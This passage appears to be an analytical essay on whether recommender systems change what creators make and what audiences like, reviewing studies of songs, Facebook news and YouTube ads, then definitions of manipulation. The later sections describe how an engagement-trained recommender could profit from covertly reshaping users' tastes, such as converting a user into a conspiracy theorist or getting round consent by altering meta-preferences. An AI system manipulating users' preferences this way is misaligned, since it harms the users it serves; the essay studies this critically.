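A ranking algorithm may reward angry posts without creators writing more of them, and if creators do write more, readers may still dislike them. Only a change in what readers like is a preference shift. The algorithm's rewards and the creators' response change what readers are offered, which can still make readers easier to satisfy. For example, a woman who likes chess will click more often once creators make more good chess videos, even if her taste stays the same.

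### One kind of content or many

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, model the second step as a competition. Each user is a list of numbers, $u$, that describes how much she values attributes such as chess or comedy. Each item is a similar list, $p$, and its value to her is the inner product $u\cdot p$ (multiply the matching numbers and add up the results). The platform knows all these numbers and shows each user the item she values most. Each creator makes one item and tries to maximize

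$$\text{expected number of users won}-\lVert p\rVert^{\beta}$$

The item's size, $\lVert p\rVert$, represents its quality, and its direction represents its genre. The exponent $\beta \ge 1$ sets how steeply the cost rises with quality.

Suppose one viewer cares only about chess, $(1,0)$, and another cares only about cooking, $(0,1)$. A pure chess video worth 1 to the first viewer costs 1 to make, and so does a pure cooking video worth 1 to the second. A single video worth 1 to both is $(1,1)$. Its size is $\sqrt2$, so it costs $(\sqrt2)^\beta = 2^{\beta/2}$.

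| $\beta$ | Cost of two pure videos | Cost of one mixed video |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that the outcome of competition between creators changes at the same point. If $\beta$ is 2 or less, there is an equilibrium (a state in which no creator gains by changing strategy alone) where everyone makes the same even mixture of chess and cooking. Above 2, creators must specialize. With any finite number of creators, the equilibrium then contains infinitely many blends of the two topics, rather than just chess channels and cooking channels.

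Specialization is less likely when viewers have similar tastes. For two equally large groups whose tastes are an angle $\theta$ apart, a single-genre equilibrium exists up to

$$\beta^*=\frac{2}{1-\cos\theta}$$

This threshold is 2 at 90 degrees, 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees. It doesn't depend on the number of creators or the general level of costs. If generative AI halved the cost of every video, creators in this model would make the same genres at a higher quality. The variety of content would change only if the new tools altered how steeply costs rise, or how expensive it is to combine attributes.

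The model holds users' tastes fixed, so it doesn't cover the third step. But it implies that a change in taste would affect supply. For example, if $\beta$ is 3 and the two groups' tastes start 90 degrees apart, creators specialize. If something brought those tastes to 60 degrees apart, the threshold would rise from 2 to 4, and a single-genre market would become possible.

Real platforms have to learn what users like, so they explore by adding some randomness to their recommendations. *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies creators who compete for exposure under learned rankings. These include matrix factorization and "two-tower" systems, in which one neural network describes the user and another describes the item. The model assumes that quality takes creators no extra effort, and it limits the size of the vector that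 represents each item. Hron and colleagues computed what creators would make for the audiences in data from MovieLens and the music site LastFM, and found that the variety of content depended strongly on how much the algorithm explored.

More exploration does not necessarily lead to more variety. Suppose each video is a vector of length 1, with one component for chess and one for cooking. A pure chess video is worth 1 to a chess viewer and 0 to a cooking viewer, while an even mixture is worth 0.71 to each, or 1.41 in total. A platform that always picks the best match will show the chess viewer the pure chess video. If the platform instead picks almost at random, only slightly favouring better matches, a creator's exposure depends roughly on the total, so the mixture gets more exposure. Exploration can therefore broaden a narrow feed when the catalogue is fixed, but it may give creators who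 can adapt a reason to make similar videos.

### Shorter songs

Music is the most familiar example of creators adapting to a platform. Hubert Léveillé Gauvin, then a doctoral student in music theory, analysed the ten biggest American hits of each year from 1986 to 2015. Over that period, the average time before the voice came in fell from about 23 seconds to about 5, the South China Morning Post reports. He linked the trend to streaming, which gives listeners instant access to millions of other songs. But most of those years came before Spotify reached the United States in 2011. SBS's *How music streaming is changing the sound and style of pop songs* adds that the biggest hit of 2012, Gotye's "Somebody That I Used to Know", opens with 20 seconds of instrumental music, and that the analysis left out genres such as indie rock, where market forces work differently.

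A later study, *Catering to the impatient digital listener*, extended the data to 2020 and added the top ten songs on Spotify from 2016. It covered five features, including tempo, song length and the time before the voice enters. The long trend towards faster composition mostly continued, but the evidence that Spotify had strengthened it was weak.

Song length has a more direct link to money. Streaming services pay per play, whatever the song's length, and Newser's *To Keep Pace With Streaming, Songs Are Shorter Today* explains that a play counts only after 30 seconds. Statista's *Mean song duration of currently streamable songs by year of release*, which draws on an analysis of 160,000 songs on Spotify, gives an average length of 4 minutes 19 seconds for songs released in 1990 and 3 minutes 17 seconds for those released in 2020. An hour of listening contains about 14 songs of the 1990 length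 or 18 of the 2020 length. Fortune (2019) notes that the average track on Drake's 2018 album was 11% shorter than on his 2016 album, and attributes the change to the payment system.

However, songs began getting shorter well before streaming, and the average song of 2020 was only two seconds longer than that of 1930. Chartmetric's *Why Songs Seem Shorter* offers two other explanations. The CD, which held up to 74 minutes of music, made long songs easier to release in the 1990s, so part of the fall since then may be a return to normal. Genre also affects length, since hip-hop and pop songs tend to be shorter than ballads and ambient tracks. Some musicians do write with streaming in mind, as a Grammy-winning producer quoted by Newser says he does. But streaming reached the whole industry within a few years, so there is no obvious group of unaffected artists to compare them with.

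### Newspapers and Facebook's ranking

In December 2013 and August 2014, Facebook updated its feed to show more quality content from news publishers and fewer uninformative posts. *Algorithmic selection and supply of political news on Facebook* (Garz and Szucs, 2023) compares German newspapers' Facebook posts with their print editions, which carry many of the same stories but aren't subject to Facebook's ranking. The updates increased the amount of substantive political news on the newspapers' Facebook pages by about 30%. Each newspaper's posts also covered the parties more evenly, mainly because of extra coverage of the Left Party, which had received little before.

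So newsrooms respond to a ranking, and the response can improve what they post. But they may have done so by posting to Facebook more of the articles they were already writing, which is a smaller adaptation than changing their journalism.

Digiday and other trade outlets report many such adjustments from interviews, but Shen (2025), in *Platforms as Editors*, measured one in the wording of headlines. Shen matched the print and online headlines of articles from eleven major American newspapers and scored each headline by its use of phrases more common among one party's members of Congress than the other's. On 19 July 2022, Facebook announced that it had changed its ranking to reduce political content. This gave newspapers less reason to slant their online headlines to suit the algorithm, if they had been doing so.

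Before the announcement, each extra point of slant in a print headline went with an extra 0.71 points of difference between the print and online versions. In the three weeks afterwards, this fell to 0.41. Shen found no such change in how positive or negative the headlines were, or in how many posts the outlets published. Shen also found no significant effect when testing randomly chosen dates without an announcement.

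The ranking itself had clearly changed, since average views per post fell by about 27%. *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) studies a longer period, using the pages of shops, sports leagues and entertainment companies as a comparison group.

But headlines that are closer to print are not necessarily less slanted. Over the same six weeks, the slant of the online versions also came to follow the slant of the print versions more closely. Each point of print slant was associated with 0.34 points of online slant before the announcement and 0.63 after it. Posts about stories with slanted print headlines therefore became more slanted, compared with posts about other stories. The simplest reading is that editors rewrote fewer headlines once rewriting brought less traffic, which is close to Shen's own explanation. The measure of slant is also crude.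 An online *New York Times* headline about a plan to "Repeal the Affordable Care Act" scored 7.17 points to the left, while the print version, about "Dismantling the Care Act", scored zero.

Shen also uses a statistical model of readers, the algorithm and outlets to estimate that changing the algorithm would remove about 90% of the extra slant in online headlines. That figure comes from a simulation and depends on how the model represents what editors want. The comparison around the announcement is better evidence, but it supports only the narrower conclusion that newsrooms adjust their headlines to a ranking within weeks.

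### Political parties after 2018

In January 2018, Facebook began to give more weight to posts that were likely to produce interactions such as comments and emoji reactions. In a memo, it defended the change by citing research that meaningful engagement with friends and family was better for people's wellbeing. But its own researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning their posts towards outrage and sensationalism, according to *Wall Street Journal* reporting quoted in *How Facebook Rewarded Outrage and Toxicity* (Goddard, 2021). *The Wall Street Journal* (2021) also reported that some European parties told Facebook they had shifted their policy positions to do better on the platform.

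One Polish party told Facebook that its messages had gone from roughly half negative to 80% negative, according to a *Washington Post* article in Stars and Stripes (2021). Dominik Batorski, founder of the analytics firm Sotrender, compared such complaints with public data on Polish parties' posts. Negative posts became more likely to be shared widely after 2018, whereas a mix of positive and negative posts seemed to do well before. The parties' own posts fit the complaint less well. Civic Platform became more negative in 2015, when it lost elections, three years before Facebook changed its algorithm. The main page of its rival, Law and Justice, became more positive after 2018. However, Batorski counted only official pages, and much of the parties' online fighting took place elsewhere.

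There is better evidence that algorithms reward certain content than that creators change their content in response. This is also true in the United States. *Facebook algorithm changes may have amplified local Republican parties* (Reuning, Whitesell and Hannah, 2022) found that posts by local Republican parties got twice as many shares as those by local Democratic parties in the first half of 2019, although the Democrats posted more. Shares bring views, as *Beyond the share button* (Giglietto and Marino, 2026) confirms with data on 130,448 widely shared links. According to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*, Reuning accepts that nobody can identify the cause without access to the algorithm, and Meta called the findings "implausible".

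Facebook later reversed part of the reward by cutting the weight of an angry-face reaction in its ranking from an initial five points to zero by October 2020. If parties had become angrier because the ranking rewarded anger, their posts should have softened after that, especially the kinds that used to attract angry faces. A year later, the head of social media for Poland's far-right Confederation party said he had not noticed much difference, but he was talking about his party's reach. Nobody appears to have compared its posts before and after the change.

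### The ten-minute video

The most careful measurement of how creators adapt concerns an advertising rule on YouTube. Videos shorter than ten minutes could have only one ad break, while longer ones could have as many as the creator wanted. Few YouTubers knew this until November 2015, when YouTube released a tool that made the option obvious. Kerkhof used that date in *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (2021) to study German channels whose typical video had been shorter than ten minutes.

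Afterwards, a new cluster of videos appeared just over the ten-minute threshold. The cluster was largest among channels that had already been making videos of nearly ten minutes, which could cross the threshold with little extra work.

Kerkhof then asked whether the chance to show more advertising also changed what the videos were about. She used how close each channel had been to the threshold beforehand. YouTubers who didn't know about the rule couldn't have chosen that distance for the sake of advertising, so it works somewhat like a random draw. Comparing channels that lengthened their videos with channels that didn't would be misleading, because YouTubers who care most about money might lengthen their videos and change their content anyway.

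In her 2024 paper in *The Economic Journal*, Kerkhof counted a video as mainstream if it carried one of the most-viewed 1% of keywords in its category that month. Gaining the option to show more advertising made YouTubers about 20 percentage points less likely to make such a video, a drop of roughly half. The effect came only from channels with at least 1,000 subscribers, perhaps because smaller ones earned too little from advertising to change their videos. Kerkhof argues that viewers dislike advertising and will leave a video if they can easily find another like it, so a YouTuber with an unusual subject can show more advertising without losing them.

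In this case a platform's rule made content more varied, contrary to the usual fear that creators all converge on whatever gets the most clicks. It is also easy to mistake a payment rule like this one for a ranking rule. Creators interviewed by Digiday said they made longer videos to gain watch time, which they believed YouTube favours. That motive might explain longer videos in general, but not a cluster just past ten minutes. According to PremiumBeat, YouTube has since lowered the advertising threshold to eight minutes. If advertising was the reason for the cluster, it should have moved to eight minutes too.

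### Did audiences come to prefer the new supply?

There is very little evidence for the third step. None of these studies asked people to choose between the old and new kinds of content both before and after the change, to see whether their choices had shifted. Most of their findings about audiences have other explanations.

In Poland, negative posts began to get more shares after 2018. People may have developed a taste for them, but Facebook's ranking had also changed, and a post that more people see will get more shares even if each reader is no more likely to share it.

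Shen's data avoid this problem because they measure the percentage of views that led to a comment, a share or a reaction. In the three weeks after Facebook's announcement, that percentage stayed at about 0.34%, and the published margin of error makes a fall of more than 10% or a rise of more than 5% unlikely. If years of online headlines had given readers a strong taste for that style, they might have reacted less when it began to fade. But three weeks is short, the headlines changed only slightly, and the people who still saw political posts may have been the keenest readers.

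Shen's model also describes a way in which audiences could adapt without any change in taste. It estimates that readers engage more with posts that match their own politics, and also with posts that are unusual for the outlet, such as a conservative headline from the *New York Times*. What counts as unusual depends on the outlet's recent posts:

$$\lambda_t=(1-\rho)\,\lambda_{t-1}+\rho\,\bar{s}_t$$

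Here $\lambda_t$ is the slant readers expect from the outlet, $\bar{s}_t$ is the average slant of its latest posts and $\rho$ is how fast expectations adjust. If an outlet that readers expect to be neutral starts publishing headlines with a slant of 2, and $\rho$ is 0.5, the surprise shrinks from 2 to 1 after one period and to 0.5 after two. The readers have learned what to expect, but their political preferences are the same as before. An outlet that relied on surprise would need increasingly slanted headlines to get the same reaction.

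On YouTube, videos with more advertising breaks got more views but fewer likes per view. Viewers were also less likely to switch channels once YouTubers had chosen more distinctive subjects. They stayed because there were fewer substitutes, and they seem to have enjoyed the videos somewhat less, which is nearly the opposite of learning to like what they were given. However, the extra advertising alone could explain the lower rate of likes.

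In music, changes in taste could be driving changes in songs. *Catering to the impatient digital listener* suggests that the industry is adjusting to audiences whose demands have already changed because being always online, with too many choices, makes them impatient. Listeners who grew up with five-second introductions may well find twenty seconds tedious, and repeated exposure could be part of the reason. But we can't tell from hit charts whether short introductions cause impatience or result from it.

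A streaming service could separate these two possibilities with an experiment. It would take songs with long introductions, edit a short version of each, and randomly assign listeners to hear only long or only short versions for several months. Then it would play both groups new songs in both versions and let them choose which to keep. If the group used to short introductions rejected the long ones more often than the other group did, the supply of short introductions would have changed their taste. The edits would have to sound natural, and the listeners couldn't already know the songs.

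### Could a recommender be rewarded for changing supply?

Even if all three steps occurred, Russell's claim would hold only if the system produced the change because it was rewarded for it. The usual ways of training and testing recommenders make that unlikely. Creators respond to their total audience, so a single recommendation has almost no effect on what they make next. A long-horizon system that learns from individual users' histories would therefore find hardly any connection between what it showed a user and what was in the catalogue a year later.

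Selecting among finished versions of a recommender can favour one that changes its users, as in the simulations by Krueger and colleagues, but it works poorly when a version changes what creators make. Suppose a company tests two rankings on random halves of its users, and creators respond to one of them by making more engaging videos. Both halves can see those videos, so engagement rises in both groups and the company doesn't attribute the rise to either ranking. The test would capture the creators' response only if each ranking had its own creators, for example if the company used one ranking throughout Poland and compared the results with the Czech Republic.

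Company employees can take creators into account even if the training process can't. After hearing the complaints from European parties, Facebook employees proposed rethinking the platform's "current incentive structures", and some suggested giving less weight to the angry emoji. They also had a commercial motive. In their internal report, they compared outrage to fast food, arguing that it keeps people coming back for a while but hurts the company in the long run.

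## Which changes of preference would count as manipulation?

Facebook's employees could object to outrage as bad for business. It is harder to say when changing someone's tastes wrongs them, because people also get tastes from teachers, friends and critics, and are often grateful.

In one hypothetical case, a streaming service keeps recommending jazz to a woman who used to play only pop, and after a year she picks jazz where she would once have picked pop. In another, a video app keeps showing angry political clips to a man who used to watch football, and after a year he craves them. Both people's tastes have changed, and both now spend more time on the services, but most of us would object only to what happened to the man.

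*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) finds that definitions of manipulation depend on the system's incentives, its intent, how well hidden the influence is, and harm. Other researchers would ask the person whether she endorses the change in her preferences.

### Incentive and intent

If engineers reward both recommenders for engagement over the year, both have an incentive to change their users, so that incentive can't explain why outrage is worse than jazz. Manipulation also doesn't require an incentive. Carroll and colleagues point out that an untrained system could behave manipulatively by chance, though this is very unlikely. To be cautious, some researchers would count all intentional influence as manipulation. But that would include software that orders maths exercises to help students learn, which would be useless if it didn't try to change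 the students.

Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as planning how the behaviour will affect some objective. They stress that this implies nothing about a machine's mind and doesn't excuse its designers. They also cite the AI and law researcher Hal Ashton, whose definition has four conditions: the system has alternatives, can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause that result, and benefits from it.

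The jazz service might meet all four if it has a model like Spotify's, which forecasts a user's future listening habits. The video app might not if it ranks clips only by the chance that he will watch the next one, since that doesn't predict whether he will come to crave them. In that case, only the jazz service would count as manipulative under this test.

Dropping intent from the definition causes a different problem, because a recommender that tried an angry clip at random, just to gather data, could then count as manipulating the viewer. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) favours including intent because intent separates chance effects from a systematic pattern. According to Carroll and colleagues, manipulation of financial markets has to be intentional under the law in the United States but not in Britain.

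Intent is also hard to measure, because many recommenders have no explicit model of the world to inspect. One proposed approach is to check whether a system would behave differently if its actions had different effects. Kasirzadeh and Evans use a similar check in their definition of user tampering.

### Hidden influence and harm

Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, meaning the person doesn't know how the system is trying to change her. They call it persuasion if she knows and agrees, and coercion if she knows and doesn't agree. The influence on the jazz listener is covert unless she signed up for something like a course in jazz, since few people know how a company picks their next song.

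The viewer may know that the app feeds his anger, complain about it to his friends, and keep watching. His awareness would make this coercion, but Carroll and colleagues also cite a definition of coercion as leaving someone only one acceptable choice, and he can close the app. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, avoid this difficulty by holding that people can be manipulated even when they know what is happening and how it works.

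Another test is whether the influence works through reasons. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), a paper on language models, explains that persuasion can work through reasons a person consciously evaluates, while manipulation often bypasses such scrutiny. This test works better for arguments than for songs. A teacher can explain what to listen for in a saxophone solo, but a playlist can only play more solos. If all influence without reasons were manipulative, the jazz service would be manipulating its listeners, and so would most radio stations.

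Harm is an easier way to tell the two cases apart. Carroll and colleagues cite a definition on which an action harms a person if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. The listener has gained a pleasure, while the viewer may have lost sleep and friends. But if the clips made him angry about a real injustice and he joined a campaign against it, whether he is better off is a political question. Manipulation can also occur without harm. Making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations because people don't bother to opt out, so it may do good while bypassing their deliberation.

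### Asking the person

Ashton and Franklin would look at "meta-preferences", a person's preferences about their own preferences. One of them dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him the taste would benefit him. The opposite case is a guilty pleasure, which a person likes but would rather not like. This test gives the results we would expect for the listener and the viewer if the listener had always wanted to understand jazz and the viewer is ashamed of enjoying the clips.

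People also care how they acquired a taste. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, call preferences of this kind "preference-change preferences". The listener might be glad to love jazz and still resent learning that the service had cultivated the taste because jazz was cheaper to license. Franklin and colleagues add that a weak meta-preference shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference. For example, a vague wish to watch less football doesn't justify hiding the cup final from a keen fan.

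The obvious way to learn people's meta-preferences is to ask them. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could warn users how an item might change them, much as film ratings warn about content, and get their consent before showing it. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, and asking after a change whether they approve of it. To give a warning, a platform must know how its recommendations affect people's tastes, which platforms have rarely measured. A system might also get around the need for consent by changing users' meta-preferences first.

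A person's approval of a changed preference may be weak evidence that the change wasn't manipulation. Slides for *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) cite an experiment in which Hall, Johansson and Strandberg secretly altered the preferences that participants had recorded. Participants often changed their views to match the false record. Similarly, if an app told a viewer that he loves political debate and then asked whether he was happy about it, he might approve because of what the app had told him.

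Even sincere answers can conflict:

| Before the change | Afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Approves | A listener who wanted to like jazz and now does |
| Approves | Regrets it | Someone who longed to be a poet and hates the life |
| Objects | Approves | A football fan who dreaded becoming angry and now thinks he was naive |
| Objects | Regrets it | A viewer who despises his own habit |

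The first and last rows are easy. The other two depend on which version of the person gets to decide.

### Which self decides?

The poet comes from Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, who adapted him from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Russell is a co-author. Their model lets a person's evaluation of the same action change with his state of mind. In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob hates them at first and values each showing at −100. One showing turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then values each at +100, so long as the system keeps going. If doing nothing is worth 0, ten steps come out like this:

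| Who judges all ten steps | Always show conspiracies | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start | −1,000 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at each step | +800 | 0 |
| Bob as he is at the end | +1,000 | 0 |

The middle row shows the objective of a long-horizon recommender, which values each click according to the user's tastes at the time of the click. Under this objective, the gains from converting Bob make up for the initial loss from the third step onward.

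Judging by Bob's final preferences is even more permissive, because it ignores his original objection. A single step is enough, since the converted Bob approves of having been shown what converted him. Any change then passes if it is thorough enough that the changed person likes the result, even if it has made a viewer crave outrage.

Judging by initial preferences protects Bob here, but it would also keep him from changing. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his tastes, the best policy by this standard is to keep him one, and to pull him back if he later drifts away by himself. Relearning his preferences from time to time may not help, because if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist, he will ask to remain one. The standard doesn't even rule out changing people. The would-be poet's initial preferences favour pushing him into poetry, although he will then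 be miserable for as long as the system keeps him there.

Carroll and colleagues point out that the same mathematics can describe influence that may seem desirable. If the recommender promoted jazz instead of conspiracies, a listener who at first can't stand jazz would give the early tracks −100 and later ones +100, and every number in the table would be the same. So no rule that uses only these numbers can allow the influence towards jazz and forbid the influence towards conspiracies.

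They compare eight objectives, and each one either allows undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their most careful proposal lets a system act only if the person's present self and every later self it could bring about would find the outcome at least as good as inaction. Under this rule, a system could lead a listener who is indifferent to jazz to love it, because her earlier self loses nothing. It couldn't lead the viewer to outrage, because the viewer's earlier self would object. But a listener who disliked jazz at first would also object, and many acquired tastes start out unpleasant. In Bob's case, the rule doesn't allow the system to take any action.

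### A doubtful neutral baseline

One way to judge whether a change counts as manipulation is to compare it with what would have happened without the recommender. For this comparison, Carroll and colleagues used random recommendations in their 2022 simulation to estimate natural preference shifts, the changes that would occur without the recommender. Ashton and Franklin liked the reasoning but found the execution inadequate.

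A random feed also influences preferences, in ways that depend on what is in the catalogue. If 1% of a service's songs are jazz, a woman who plays 20 random songs a day hears about 73 jazz tracks in a year. That may be too few for her to develop a taste for jazz, so a service that helped her to love it would seem to be influencing her unnaturally. If a fifth of all uploaded clips are angry, a man who watches 100 random clips a day sees about 20 angry ones. If he came to crave them, that change would count as natural.

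The baseline could instead be a chronological feed, a competitor's recommender or no platform at all, as Carroll and colleagues noted in 2023. Whether a change counts as manipulation can depend on which baseline is used. The experiment on X found that the algorithm moved people to the right *compared with the chronological feed*, which has its own mix of accounts and favours whoever posts most often. A natural change is also not necessarily a good one. People become more extreme without recommenders too, and a system that had to copy their natural development could never help them do better than they would have without it.

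### Telling the platform what you want

Platforms have begun to let users say what they want to see instead of leaving the system to infer it from clicks. In October 2026, Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* announced controls that let Facebook users add and manage topics and describe in their own words what they want more or less of. A language model interprets the text, and Meta says recommendations change within the same session. Meta's Threads has a similar feature, "Dear Algo". Kumari's *Tired of AI slop?* (2026) notes that users can influence but not fully control their feeds this way, because Facebook's ranking systems still choose what to show.

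Meta combines the wishes users write down with what it already infers from their behaviour. Trattner (2026), who researches news recommenders, asks in *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* what happens when the two conflict. Trattner objects that if an instruction is just one more signal, users can't tell when it will stop having an effect.

Suppose the viewer has finished 40 of the last 50 angry clips, or 80%. He writes that he wants fewer of them. The system counts this as 50 unfinished clips, which lowers its estimate of his chance of finishing one from 80% to 40%. It shows him fewer, but he still finishes 80% of those he sees. The estimate rises to 53% after 50 more clips and to 67% after 200. By then his request has lost most of its effect, although he never withdrew it.

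The user may have changed his mind, or he may be giving in to a habit he still wants to break, and watch time can't show which. Trattner wants platforms to honour an explicit pause or removal for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it, while a softer "show less" could keep adapting. Trattner also wants users to be able to suspend one inferred interest without losing the others, and to know what will replace it. Existing controls fall short of this. TikTok says its topic settings don't remove a subject entirely, and after a reset Instagram starts personalizing again from new behaviour, so an unwanted interest could return.

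European law doesn't settle the conflict either. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommenders and any ways users can influence them, and the largest platforms must offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Trattner points out that neither rule gives users a general right to a full reset. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on protecting minors recommend permanent resets and feedback with lasting effects, but the guidelines are voluntary.

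A binding instruction gives authority to the viewer as he was when he wrote it. If he permanently bans angry clips, that decision overrides his later wishes, even though he might by then have sound reasons to follow politics. If he can lift the ban with a tap, he will make the decision while craving the clips. A one-month ban, after which the system asks him again, is a compromise, provided he has seen little enough outrage that month to answer differently than he would while craving it. But a viewer who already craved outrage before he first opened the settings may write that he wants more.
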